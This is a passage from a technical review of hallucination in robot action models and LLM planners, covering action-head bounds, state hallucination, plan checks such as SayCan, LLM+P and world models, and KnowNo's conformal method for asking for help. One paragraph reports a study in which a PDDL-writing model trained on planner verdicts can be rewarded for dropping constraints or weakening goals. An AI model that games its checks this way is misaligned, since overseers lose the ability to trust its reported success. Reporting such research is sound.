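A simpler calculation gives the same figure. The two margins keep the routes at least 2 cm apart, so the noise has to change by at least 0.2 to get from one to the other. The normal curve is about 0.4 high at its centre, so a strip 0.2 wide there contains about 8 percent of the probability. An action head with this sensitivity can therefore put at most about 46 percent on each of two equally used routes.

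A higher sensitivity lowers the bound, because the movement crosses the gap over a smaller range of noise. At 50 cm per unit, the bound is about 1.6 percent. But Soh and Lim point out that smoother models, which are less sensitive, tend to train more stably and behave more consistently.

Further experiments tested the theory on small networks whose valid actions formed parallel strips separated by forbidden gaps. The networks trained only on valid actions but still produced invalid ones, and the rate of invalid actions rose roughly in proportion to the number of strips. These experiments support the mathematics but did not involve a robot.

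One solution is for the planner to choose "left" or "right" before the action head generates the details, since no option lies halfway between the two. Soh and Lim cite two earlier systems that combined discrete choices with continuous movements and performed better as a result. This approach makes the planner responsible for choosing an open route.

The action head can also drop a route. If it goes left 99 percent of the time and right 0.5 percent, the bound falls to about 0.4 percent, and if it never goes right, the theorem no longer implies any errors. However, a robot that can only take the left route gets stuck when a chair blocks it.

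The result does not apply if the valid movements are all connected. An arm that can lift the mug over an obstacle may have a continuous range of valid paths from the left side to the right. Very small movements are often connected too, since turning a joint by one degree rarely hits anything. But a series of small, safe movements can lead the robot up to the island, where it makes no further progress.

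### Movements that need precision

Some movements are difficult even when all the valid ones form a single group. A robot can grasp a mug from any side and at a range of heights, but the hand must be at the right distance and point at the mug. Soh and Lim describe such a grasp with seven numbers. Valid grasps can vary in only two independent ways, so the other five dimensions must be correct to within some tolerance $\delta$. For small tolerances, the volume of acceptable grasps is proportional to $\delta^5$. Halving the tolerance shrinks that volume to 1/32, so the action head must concentrate its probability 32 times as densely to keep the same success rate.

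In general, for $d$ dimensions of which $k$ are free,

$$H \;\geq\; 1 - C\,\delta^{\,d-k}\,p_{\max},$$

where $C$ depends on the shape of the set of ideal movements and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability density near it.

Soh and Lim describe three possible outcomes as the tolerance shrinks. The action head can *collapse* a wide range of noise into a tiny range of movements, or *fold* many separate ranges of noise onto the same movements. If it does neither, it must hallucinate. Flow matching cannot fold, in theory, because each of its steps is reversible, but it can collapse gradually. If no step can shrink any direction to less than 80 percent of its size, making the tolerance for the mug ten times finer raises the minimum number of steps by about 7.

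Precision is achievable, though strong collapse makes a network harder to train. A designer can also reduce the problem by having the model choose only the angle and height of the grasp while ordinary software calculates the rest, or by using a controller with a touch sensor to correct the last few millimetres.

### Long tasks and imperfect checkers

These failures compound over a long task, as errors do in a long chain of reasoning, but Soh and Lim's version of the argument does not assume that the failures are independent. For each step, they take the highest probability of a useful action across all states from which the robot can still reach the goal in time. The chance of completing the task is at most the product of these probabilities. A mistake that the robot still has time to repair does not count as a failure.

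Longer action chunks mean fewer decisions, but each decision is harder because the whole chunk has to be valid. A common compromise is to generate a long chunk, carry out only the beginning, and then generate a new one.

Another approach is to generate several complete plans and use a checker to reject the bad ones. Soh and Lim analyse a planner that makes a limited number of attempts, uses the first plan that passes, and abstains if none does. Allowing more attempts raises both the chance of finding a good plan and the chance that the checker passes a bad one.

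Suppose 1 percent of the plans are good, and the checker passes 95 percent of good plans and 5 percent of bad ones. Out of 10,000 plans, 95 of the 100 good ones pass, along with 495 of the 9,900 bad ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{passed}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.16 .$$

The checker judges 95 percent of all plans correctly, yet about 84 percent of the plans it passes are bad. More attempts do not change this share. They only make it more likely that the robot will act, as the following figures show for a checker whose mistakes are independent:

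| Maximum attempts | Abstains | Uses a good plan | Uses a bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| 20 | 30% | 11% | 59% |
| 100 | under 1% | 16% | 84% |

The checker could pass only about one in every 2,000 bad plans if 95 percent of the passed plans were to be good. Improving the planner is often more realistic. If 20 percent of its plans were good, about 83 percent of those passed by the original checker would be good.

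Soh and Lim therefore recommend using the checker's results to improve later proposals. If a cupboard is locked, for example, the planner can discard every plan that begins by opening it. Discarding half of the bad plans without losing any good ones raises the share of good plans from 1 to almost 2 percent. If the share doubles every round, it reaches 64 percent in the seventh round.

For long tasks, the initial share of good plans can shrink exponentially with the number of steps. Soh and Lim prove that if each round multiplies this share by a constant factor, the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to the length of the task. If the share grows only in proportion to the number of rounds, the planner needs exponentially many rounds. Even the faster method requires a checker accurate enough to avoid passing a bad plan in any round.

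### Carrying on after a missed grasp

A robot can also make movements that are physically possible but no longer fit the situation. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) use *state hallucination* to mean that a VLA continues as if it had done something it has not, such as picking up a cup.

Three types of hallucination can occur when a robot tries to move an object. In a grasp hallucination, the gripper closes without touching the object. In a transport hallucination, the robot moves its closed gripper to the destination despite having failed to grasp the object. In a place hallucination, the gripper opens at the destination with nothing in it.

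Lee and colleagues tested OpenVLA on three simulated tasks with changes in lighting and background, and $\pi_{0.5}$ on six simulated kitchen tasks. All the tasks involved picking something up and putting it somewhere else. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome, before and after the proposed repair.

| Outcome | OpenVLA | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any state hallucination | 70.0 → 44.0 | 40.0 → 22.9 |
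| Grasp hallucination | 70.0 → 44.0 | 39.0 → 22.9 |
| Transport hallucination | 38.0 → 20.0 | 7.6 → 3.8 |
| Place hallucination | 16.0 → 6.0 | 1.9 → 0.0 |
| Task completed | 26.0 → 58.0 | 41.9 → 54.3 |
| Task completed without state hallucination | 16.0 → 52.0 | 39.0 → 52.4 |

Before the repair, about 81 percent of OpenVLA's failed runs and 64 percent of $\pi_{0.5}$'s included a state hallucination. But a robot that misjudges a distance also closes its gripper in empty air, so the grasp figures include ordinary aiming errors. The transport figures are better evidence that a robot continues despite a failure, and they are much lower, especially for $\pi_{0.5}$.

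The repair changes activity inside the VLA's network. Lee and colleagues separated this activity into individual features with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. They found features that were strong in failed runs with state hallucination and weak in successful ones. They then retrained the VLA to weaken five of these features and strengthen five that they had linked to success. Each feature was tied to a region of the image, such as the gripper or the target object.

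On average, the repair preserved 89 percent of previously correct behaviour and turned 40 percent of failed runs into successes. A cruder method, which trained the models away from their own failed movements, left OpenVLA unable to complete any task. In 50 runs on a real robot arm, divided between the two models, the repair raised the share of successes without state hallucination by an average of 20 percentage points.

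The full method lowered the average hallucination rate from 55.0 to 33.5 percent, while a version that ignored image regions when selecting features lowered it only to 45.8 percent. The researchers did not compare the repair with ordinary extra training on successful runs, which might have produced some of the same improvement. OpenVLA still hallucinated in 44 percent of runs after the repair.

### The robot's own joint readings

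One likely cause of this behaviour is that VLAs rely too much on joint readings. In successful demonstrations, a raised arm with a closed gripper almost always holds the object, so the readings are a good guide to task progress, but they can look the same after a missed grasp. Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026) add in *FoRe* that successful demonstrations contain few examples of going back to try again.

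Li and colleagues tested this explanation on a real arm by closing the gripper early, near a cup but not around it. The joint readings were then consistent with a grasp, but the cameras showed the cup outside the gripper. The VLA continued to the destination in 46 of 50 trials. When the researchers set the joint readings to zero, it continued in only 17 trials and went back to the cup in the other 33. However, zeroing the readings also cut its success rate in normal use from 70 to 40 percent. Part of that drop may have come from the unfamiliar input, so the test does not show how well a VLA trained without joint readings would work.

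*VREgo* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in a robot model trained on human demonstrations recorded with a headset. Switching the reported state of the gripper between open and closed also switched the first predicted gripper command in 146 of 155 predictions from one episode. Blanking the camera image did not change that command.

The same episode shows that a robot can repeatedly plan the right action without ever carrying it out. In 144 of the 155 predictions, the 50-step chunk included opening the gripper, always at step 48. The robot carried out only the beginning of each chunk before generating another, so it kept postponing the release. Generating long chunks and using only their beginnings can therefore cause errors as well as prevent them.

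Joint readings are useful, so researchers have tried to supplement them. Li and colleagues added a separate VLM that uses camera images to assess the current stage of the task, for example by detecting that the cream cheese is not in the gripper. On eight simulated tasks with dropped, swapped or relocated objects, the success rate rose from 36 to 59 percent. In their main test on a real arm, successful runs after a dropped object rose from 7 to 15 out of 20.

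Peng and colleagues used a force sensor instead. If the gripper has been commanded to hold something but the measured force is close to zero, the system switches to a separate model trained to retry the grasp. In simulated tasks with a suction gripper, the system raised the success rate from 69.2 to 87.6 percent for a model called VLA-Adapter and from 85.9 to 92.4 percent for $\pi_{0.5}$. On a real robot, the gains were 25.0 and 21.7 percentage points. The system also used separate models for grasping and transport, so the force check may not explain the whole improvement. Force alone cannot show whether the robot is holding the right object. *MIM-VLA* (2026) explores using the position, speed and electric current of the gripper's motor as another source of information about contact.

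Joint readings can help a VLA make better use of its cameras. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered the target object in the image and measured how much the activity in each layer of the network changed. The change grew towards the middle layers and faded in the layers closest to the output. Their method carries information forward from earlier layers, more strongly when the arm is moving steadily than when it is turning or changing speed.

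The method raised success rates in simulation by an average of 4.0 percentage points. In one set of tasks, it raised OpenVLA's success rate from 30.3 to 36.0 percent, while a version that ignored the arm's motion scored 27.8 percent. On a real robot, the full method succeeded in 19 of 40 trials, compared with 17 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The simulated results suggest that joint readings are useful as information about the arm, but they cause problems when a VLA also treats them as information about the object.

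### How far the comparison with text goes

Errors in text and movement are most alike in the trade-off between variety and validity. A continuous action head that uses both routes around the island must sometimes go through it, while one that keeps to a single route can avoid this. Kalai and colleagues summarise work on breadth that shows a similar trade-off in language models, which must either produce some invalid text or leave out some valid text. In both cases, training only on valid examples does not solve the problem. State hallucination also resembles snowballing in text, because the robot, like the language model, continues from its own earlier mistake.

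The causes can be very different, however. A language model that invents a birthday lacks a fact that a document could supply. Soh and Lim's action head already has every relevant fact about the scene and fails because of how it converts noise into movement. In state hallucination, the joint readings may be accurate, since the gripper really is closed. Lee and colleagues identify state hallucination by what the robot does, though they describe the robot as acting on a false belief. A simpler explanation is that the VLA follows the sequence that usually goes with those readings.

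Methods for handling errors in text can also fail for movements. Disagreement between repeated answers is a useful warning of error in text, but a robot that goes left on one run and right on the next may be correct both times. Averaging helps with numerical estimates, but averaging a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right can produce a path straight through it.

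## Checking plans before they are carried out

A designer can place a check between the language model and the robot's motors, so that the robot is less likely to carry out a wrong plan. Researchers have developed five main kinds. The system can weight each step by the robot's chance of completing it, report the result of each step to the language model, or pass the task to a planner that follows formal rules. It can also run the situation in a physics simulator, or predict the outcome with a learned world model. A designer would probably add them in roughly this order, because the later ones need a more detailed model of the robot's surroundings.

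### Weighting steps by what the robot can do now

When someone spills a drink and asks a robot for help, a language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the kitchen has none. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, introduced a system called SayCan to prevent this. The model can choose only from the robot's list of skills, and the software gives each skill $\pi$ the score

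$$p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\; \times\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi).$$

The first factor is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's description $\ell_\pi$ as the next step for the instruction $i$. The second is the estimated probability that the robot will complete the skill ($c_\pi$) from the current state $s$. Suppose the model assigns 0.6 to "vacuum the spill" and 0.3 to "take the sponge", but the robot's chances of completing them are 0.1 and 0.8. The products are 0.06 and 0.24, so the robot takes the sponge. The software then adds that step to the text and scores every skill again, repeating until "done" scores highest.

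The completion estimates come from a *value function*, a network trained on successful and failed attempts at each skill. For "pick up the apple", it gives a high value when an apple is in view and a low one when the robot faces empty space.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, 84 percent of the plans were correct and the robot completed 74 percent of the tasks. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 percent. Without the completion estimates, only 67 percent of the plans in the mock kitchen were correct. The estimates helped most on 11 instructions that depended on the current situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it, where they raised the share of correct plans from 18 to 64 percent.

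The language model caused 65 percent of the remaining errors. It often stopped too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects, and it had trouble with requests such as "a snack that isn't an apple". Wrong completion estimates caused the other 35 percent.

SayCan's rule also picks the step with the highest score even when every score is low. In a kitchen without a dishwasher, "open the dishwasher" should score close to 0, but the robot could then choose "put the knives in the cupboard" instead. A designer can set a minimum score below which the robot asks for help, but this will not stop a step that is easy and relevant but unsafe, such as putting a hot pan on a plastic tray.

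SayCan's main drawback is the work of training a completion estimate for every skill, and Ahn and colleagues list 551 skills. The software also needs the probabilities that the language model gives to chosen texts, which some commercial developers do not provide. An open-source version of SayCan replaces the completion estimates with an object detector. This takes less work, but an object in view may still be out of reach.

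Later systems also consider what comes after the next step. Text2Motion, which Kevin Lin and colleagues published in 2023, estimates whether a whole sequence of skills is feasible, because the way a robot grasps an object can make a later step impossible. SayCanPay, by Rishi Hazra and colleagues, adds an estimate of how much each step contributes to reaching the goal.

On the causal-planning benchmark of Lu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered only 46 percent of the multiple-choice questions on judging whether a step is possible. A builder who asks a current language model to check each step of a plan can therefore still benefit from a separate estimate based on the robot's own attempts.

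### Reporting the result of each step

SayCan assumes that each step worked. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) adds plain-language reports to the language model's prompt before it chooses the next step. These reports cover whether the last skill succeeded and which objects are in the scene. The model can also ask a person questions. In one example, the robot failed to lift a purple block, a person explained that it was too heavy, and the model proposed finding a lighter one.

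The researchers compared this method with SayCan in 120 runs on a real kitchen robot. In some runs, people deliberately made a skill fail. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Tasks | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | 50.0 | 62.5 | 75.0 |
| Moving objects between places | 50.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| Using drawers | 83.3 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
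| Moving objects, disturbed | 12.5 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| Moving objects between places, disturbed | 0.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| Using drawers, disturbed | 0.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| All runs | 30.8 | 48.7 | 60.4 |

Each cell is based on few runs, but the overall gain is large. People supplied the object lists, so the last column overstates how well a fully automatic system could have done in that kitchen. In a separate test, a real robot arm stacked blocks and sorted objects using automatic reports. It succeeded in 20 percent of runs when the model received only an object list at the start, and in 90 percent when the model received both kinds of report after every step.

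A short calculation shows why feedback helps so much. Suppose each skill works 80 percent of the time and a plan has five steps. The plan succeeds with probability $0.8^5$, or 33 percent. If the system detects a fraction $d$ of the failures and retries once, the chance of completing a step becomes

$$0.8 + 0.2 \times d \times 0.8 .$$

The whole plan succeeds 82 percent of the time if the detector catches every failure, 75 percent if it misses one in ten, and 53 percent if it misses half. The calculation assumes that a failed attempt does no harm, so it applies to a missed grasp but not to a dropped glass.

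A detector can give the model a false history by reporting success after a failure, or cause needless retries by reporting failure after a success. Huang and colleagues also saw the language model ignore correct reports and propose skills involving objects that were not there, as small models in *HEAL* sometimes did. Feedback covers only what the detector checks for, so a simulator that reports only blocked steps, as in *SIMMER*, will not reveal a contaminated board.

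Some current models can produce the reports themselves. Lu and colleagues note that Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 supports success detection. But detecting a failed step is different from recognising beforehand that a task is impossible, and a preview version of the same model seldom abstained when given Yeke and colleagues' unsuitable instructions. Feedback also takes time, because the system has to run a detector and query the language model again after every step.

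### Letting a formal planner find the steps

A *classical planner* is a program that searches for actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Most classical planners are guaranteed to return only correct plans for the problem they receive, and to find a plan if one exists and they have enough time. The standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A *domain file* defines the possible actions, and a *problem file* lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. An action for loading a knife could look like this:

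```
(:action load
  :parameters (?k - knife ?d - dishwasher)
  :precondition (and (holding ?k) (open ?d))
  :effect (and (in ?k ?d) (hand-empty)
               (not (holding ?k))))
```

The robot can load knife `?k` into dishwasher `?d` only if it is holding the knife and the dishwasher is open. Afterwards, the knife is in the dishwasher and the robot's hand is empty.

The simplest way to use these rules is to let the language model write the plan and have a *validator* test it. The validator in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) checks each action's preconditions against the current state, then checks whether the goal holds at the end. If a plan opens the dishwasher and then loads a knife that hasn't been picked up, the validator rejects the plan at the second step because `holding` is false.

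Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, gave the language model a smaller role. It translates the user's request into a problem file, a classical planner finds the steps, and the model translates them back into ordinary language. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 20 tasks in each of seven areas, with these percentages of correct plans:

| Tasks | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with a classical planner |
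|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0 | 100 |
| Carrying objects between rooms | 50 | 100 |
| Rearranging blocks | 30 | 90 |
| Changing tyres | 15 | 90 |
| Storing crates | 25 | 85 |
| Building towers | 0 | 20 |
| Painting floor tiles | 0 | 0 |

The cocktail tasks show how formal rules can prevent errors that a robot would not detect as it made them. GPT-4's own plans reused shot glasses without cleaning them. A domain file can make a clean glass a precondition, so the planner has to include a washing step before reusing one. A kitchen robot's designer could apply the same kind of rule to a cutting board that has held raw chicken.

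These results depended on an expert writing each domain file and on a prompt that included a worked example of a translation. Without that example, the system solved none of the tasks. Most of the remaining failures came from faulty problem files. In the painting tasks, for instance, GPT-4 left out which tiles were next to each other, so the planner found no solution. A report of "no plan" can therefore mean either that the task is impossible or that the translation is wrong.

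A mistranslation is more dangerous when the resulting problem can still be solved. Suppose a user asks the robot to load two knives and the model lists only `knife1`. The planner returns a plan to open the dishwasher, pick up `knife1` and load it. A validator accepts the plan because every precondition holds and the plan reaches the stated goal, but the other knife stays on the counter.

In the kitchen without a dishwasher, the model might add `dishwasher1` to the list of objects. The planner would then produce a logically valid plan that relies on a dishwasher that does not exist. A designer can prevent this by having the vision software write the objects and the starting state, so that the language model writes only the goal. If the goal then included `dishwasher1`, the planning software would reject it because the problem file does not contain that object.

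Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tried to catch mistranslations automatically. Their system checks that the translated file is readable and uses the domain's terms correctly, runs a planner and validates the plan. A language model then compares the file with the original request. If any check fails, the translating model can revise the file up to twice. Repair helped in several settings, but files that passed every check often differed substantially from the reference files. Some differences may be harmless, since two files can describe a task equally well, but the differences are still a reason not to treat the final comparison as proof of a faithful translation. Problems that involved time or quantities remained especially difficult.

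Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, measured how often this goes wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write both PDDL files, using a planner's verdicts as the training signal. A model trained this way can be rewarded for dropping constraints or weakening the goal. The trained model solved 70.8 percent of tasks in four areas, but only 66.3 percent with a faithful translation, so about one in sixteen of its solutions was for a different problem. LLM+P, which used the larger GPT-4o, solved 35.5 percent in the same test. It solved none of the tasks that involved carrying objects with grippers, compared with 95 percent or more in the original LLM+P study, possibly because that study supplied an expert's domain file.

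Feedback from the robot can also expose a faulty translation. *PSALM-V* (2025) shows a language model the result of running a plan and asks it to correct the problem file, for example by changing "the arm is empty" to "the arm is not empty". But the robot has to act on the faulty file first, so this method suits trials in which mistakes have minor consequences.

### Running the question in a physics simulator

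A physics simulator can calculate when a mug will slide off a tilted tray, whereas PDDL can only state that the tray is level or tilted. Ruibo Liu and colleagues introduced the use of a simulator with language models in *Mind's Eye*, presented in 2023. Their system turns a question into code for the simulator MuJoCo, runs it, and adds the result to the language model's input. They reported average accuracy gains of 27.9 percentage points with no worked examples in the prompt and 46.0 points with a few. The questions came from six standard kinds of scene, such as free fall and inclined planes, so the gains may be smaller for a cluttered kitchen.

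*Mind's Eye* runs one simulation per question. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can design a series of experiments. Each of its 105 scenes leaves out information needed for the answer, such as which of two spheres is hollow. The model can use 26 commands to apply forces, take measurements and advance time, within a limit of 5, 10, 15 or 20 turns.

With a limit of 20 turns, the accuracy of seven models ranged from 28 percent for Qwen 3.5 to 67 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raising the limit from 5 turns to 20 increased Gemini's accuracy from 29.5 to 66.7 percent, but GPT-5.5 stayed at about 51 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 at 40.5 percent. All the models had the simulator, so these results do not measure how much it helped them.

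Many errors came from how the models used the simulator. In one scene, a model had to find the angle at which an object starts to slide. It submitted the surface's existing angle without tilting the surface to see what happened, although it had three of its five turns left. GPT-5.5 answered 81 percent of the easiest questions correctly. On questions that involved one physical concept but a longer procedure, it scored 37 percent, the best result of the seven models. Strict marking accounts for some of the errors, since Chan and colleagues found 150 essentially correct answers that the automatic marker had rejected.

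A robot's designer can avoid much of this difficulty by writing the experiment in advance and letting the model supply only the objects. The simulator still needs accurate physical values. A mug on a tilted tray starts to slide when the tangent of the tilt angle exceeds the friction coefficient. This happens at about 17 degrees for a coefficient of 0.3 and 11 degrees for 0.2. If the robot plans to tilt the tray by 14 degrees and the simulator uses 0.3 when the true value is 0.2, the mug will stay put in the simulation but slide in reality. Running the simulation with several plausible coefficients would show that the result depends on friction, and the robot could then keep the tray flatter.

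Besides computing time, the main difficulty in simulating a plan is building an accurate model of the scene. Cameras do not directly measure mass or friction, and liquids and soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones.

### Predicting the outcome with a learned world model

A world model learns from recordings what tends to follow an action, so nobody has to enter each object's mass. The system generates several candidate movements, uses the model to predict the outcome of each, and chooses the one with the best predicted outcome. The robot usually carries out only part of that movement before the system predicts again.

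World models can also help a language model answer questions about space. *MindJourney* (2025) lets a VLM explore imagined views around a single photograph before answering. This improved the accuracy of four VLMs on a test of spatial reasoning, although the test did not involve robot plans.

The prediction itself can be a hallucination. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation and video games. They describe three types of hallucination:

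- A *perceptual* hallucination occurs before any prediction. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model may reproduce the player's position correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- An *action-marginalized* hallucination ignores the action. The model generates a plausible video that would look much the same whatever the robot did. The researchers test for this by swapping actions between recordings and measuring whether the prediction error rises.
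- A *scene-diverging* hallucination is an impossible event in a longer prediction. In the game Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

An action-marginalized hallucination makes a world model useless as a check, because a safe movement and a dangerous one lead to the same prediction.

Hallucinations were most common in situations that the training data covered poorly. The researchers found three warning signs that can be measured while the model runs. The first is a large change in a predicted state when the software turns it into an image and encodes that image again. The second is a prediction that keeps shifting while the model refines it, and the third is disagreement between predictions that start from different random noise. Fast movement raises all three, so the researchers divide each by the amount of motion in the scene. On about 9,000 new recordings of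 the training tasks, each sign had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the prediction error.

Changing the mix of training data reduced hallucination. Originally, the 20 tasks with the most data supplied 26 percent of all frames and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7 percent. When the researchers continued training with every task equally represented, predictions became more accurate and more responsive to actions. Image quality improved by 0.88 decibels over the original model, or about 18 percent less squared error. Some of this improvement may have come from the additional training itself.

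The researchers also collected 50 recordings for each of ten new tasks and trained the model further on these recordings. The table gives the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the system used the model to choose actions. Choosing actions at random scored 0.118.

| Additional data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Recordings with no action | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen where the warning sign was high | 0.325 |
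| Expert software, or people playing | 0.362 each |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

Recordings with little useful behaviour lowered the score, so the kind of data mattered as well as the amount. Small differences are uncertain because each score comes from three attempts per task.

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination in world models is inherently a data coverage problem. Their results show that coverage matters a great deal, but they tested only one size of model, so they cannot rule out that size or design also has a large effect. They also acknowledge that their findings may not apply to real robots, whose sensors are noisy and give incomplete information.

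The researchers used the warning signs to seek out situations that the model predicted badly. A robot checking a plan should do the opposite, and reject a movement or look again when the signs are strong. Otherwise, a search for the best predicted outcome may favour movements whose good results are hallucinated. Training also takes substantial data and computing. This fairly small model needed 427 hours of recordings and 58 days of computing on a single high-end chip, or the equivalent on several.

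### Comparing and combining the checks

| Check | Catches | Misses | Main cost | Evidence from real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by feasibility | Steps the robot cannot do now | Feasible steps that are wrong or unsafe | A completion estimate for every skill | 101 instructions in two kitchens |
| Feedback after each step | Failed skills, changes in the scene | Harm already done, anything the detector overlooks | A detector and a new query after every step | 120 kitchen runs, plus tests with a tabletop arm |
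| Formal planner | Missing steps, wrong order, broken rules | Mistranslations, rules absent from the domain file | Expert rules for each domain | One tidying demonstration |
| Physics simulator | Tipping, sliding and collisions | Wrong masses, friction or geometry | An accurate model of the scene | None in *Mind's Eye* or *PhysMent* |
| Learned world model | Bad outcomes in familiar situations | Its own hallucinations | Recordings and training | None in the study by Hansen and Wang |

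The best-tested combination is feasibility weighting with feedback, which Huang and colleagues ran on the kitchen robot. There is much less evidence for formal planning on a real robot. Liu and colleagues demonstrated it on a home robot that put away a mustard bottle and threw out a soup can. The classical planner found a route with a cost of 22, compared with 31 for the language model's plan. This one success shows that the method can work outside a simulator, but not how often it does. None of these studies combined all five checks on one robot.

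Several checks can also share one mistake. If the vision software labels a white cabinet "dishwasher", the formal planner will accept it as a dishwasher, and so will a simulator that builds its scene from the same labels. A check that uses a different source of information, such as a force sensor that detects no handle to pull, is more likely to catch the error. Catching such errors matters because even a fairly accurate check can pass mostly bad plans when good ones are rare, as in Soh and Lim's analysis of imperfect checkers.

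## Getting the robot to ask or refuse

When a check rejects a plan, the robot can ask the user a question, look again, or decline the task. The right choice depends on what is uncertain.

If a user asks for "the mug" and there are two on the counter, the robot should ask which one, because only the user can say. If the robot has seen only half the counter, it should look at the rest. If the user wants a roasting tin heated in a microwave that is too small for it, the robot should decline, because neither an answer nor a second look will help. The same request can call for different responses. *SG-CoT* (2026) points out that "Pick up the cup" is unclear both when there are several cups and when there are none. The robot should ask which cup the user means if there are several. If it sees none, it should search first and decline if the search fails.

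Unclear requests seem to be common. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, showed 50 people videos of rooms and had them write 500 questions for a robot. About 32 percent of the questions lacked information the robot would need. People in their own kitchens might phrase their questions differently, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The robot also has to detect its own uncertainty. *PARAssist* (2026) cites a method that shuffles the objects in the scene description and treats a change in the planned action as a sign that the request is ambiguous. A language model can also classify requests directly. *Take That for Me* (2025) describes CLARA, a system that sorts commands into "clear" and "ambiguous or impossible", although ambiguous and impossible commands need different responses. Neither method lets a designer set how often the robot may be wrong.

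### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a system called KnowNo that lets the designer set an error rate. A language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. Using single letters avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length.

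These probabilities may be badly calibrated. KnowNo therefore sets its threshold by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that works as follows:

1. Collect calibration cases. Each has a scene, a request, a list of options, and the correct option as marked by a person.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model gave the correct option little weight.
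3. Choose an error allowance $\epsilon$. Sort the $N$ scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position $(N+1)(1-\epsilon)$, rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. In a new situation, keep every option for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cut-off.
5. Act if exactly one option remains. Otherwise, ask.

With 99 cases and an allowance of 10 percent, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, since $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the options are the blue mug at 0.55, the white mug at 0.30, a glass at 0.10 and a bowl at 0.05, the robot keeps the two mugs and asks which one the user wants.

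The method works because a new case from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Its score therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest when added to the other 99, and if it is, the correct option passes the cut-off. The model does not have to be accurate or well calibrated for this to hold. A worse model gives correct options less probability, which raises the cut-off and leaves more options, so the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, it was biased towards the letters D and E regardless of their content. It still met the target for correct plans, but it would have needed help in 86 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for Google's PaLM 2.

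### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees *coverage*, meaning that on average, over new cases like the calibration ones, the remaining options include the correct one at least 90 percent of the time. If the user always answers correctly, the robot also chooses the correct step at least that often.

The target holds "on average" across possible sets of calibration cases, so coverage can fall below it for a particular set. With 99 cases, about one set in a hundred would give a true coverage below 82 percent. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a slightly stricter cut-off, so that the target would hold with 99 percent probability for their set.

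The guarantee also does not cover how often the robot is right when it acts without asking. Suppose it asks in 80 percent of cases and acts alone in the other 20. If all the errors that 90 percent coverage permits occur when it acts alone, half of those actions are wrong. A buyer should therefore request a separate error rate for unassisted actions.

Errors compound over a multi-step plan, so KnowNo scores each calibration plan by the lowest probability the correct option had at any step. The cut-off set from these scores covers the entire plan.

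The guarantee can fail in several ways:

- **A new house.** If the calibration kitchens rarely had two similar mugs and the new one has twelve, the new cases do not come from the same source, and the 90 percent no longer applies. The designer has to collect new cases.
- **A list without the correct option.** If nobody has listed the white mug, no cut-off can bring it back. Option E reduces this problem, because the user can supply the missing step when E remains. But the model has to give E enough probability, and the calibration cases have to include such omissions about as often as real use does.
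- **An error in perception.** Ren and colleagues describe a request to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the vision software misses the plastic bowl, the model may give the metal one a probability of 0.95, and the robot will put it in the microwave without asking. Calibration on perfect scene lists does not account for this.

### Results on real robots

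Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on an arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with a simpler method that adds options in order of confidence until their total probability passes a threshold. They tuned that threshold to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation. All figures are percentages.

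| Task and method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75) | 76 | 74 | 58 of steps, 92 of trials |
| Sorting, simpler method | 76 | 72 | 72 of steps, 100 of trials |
| Sorting, never asks | 41 | 38 | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85) | 87 | 76 | 67 of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87 | 75 | 81 of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62 | 51 | 0 |

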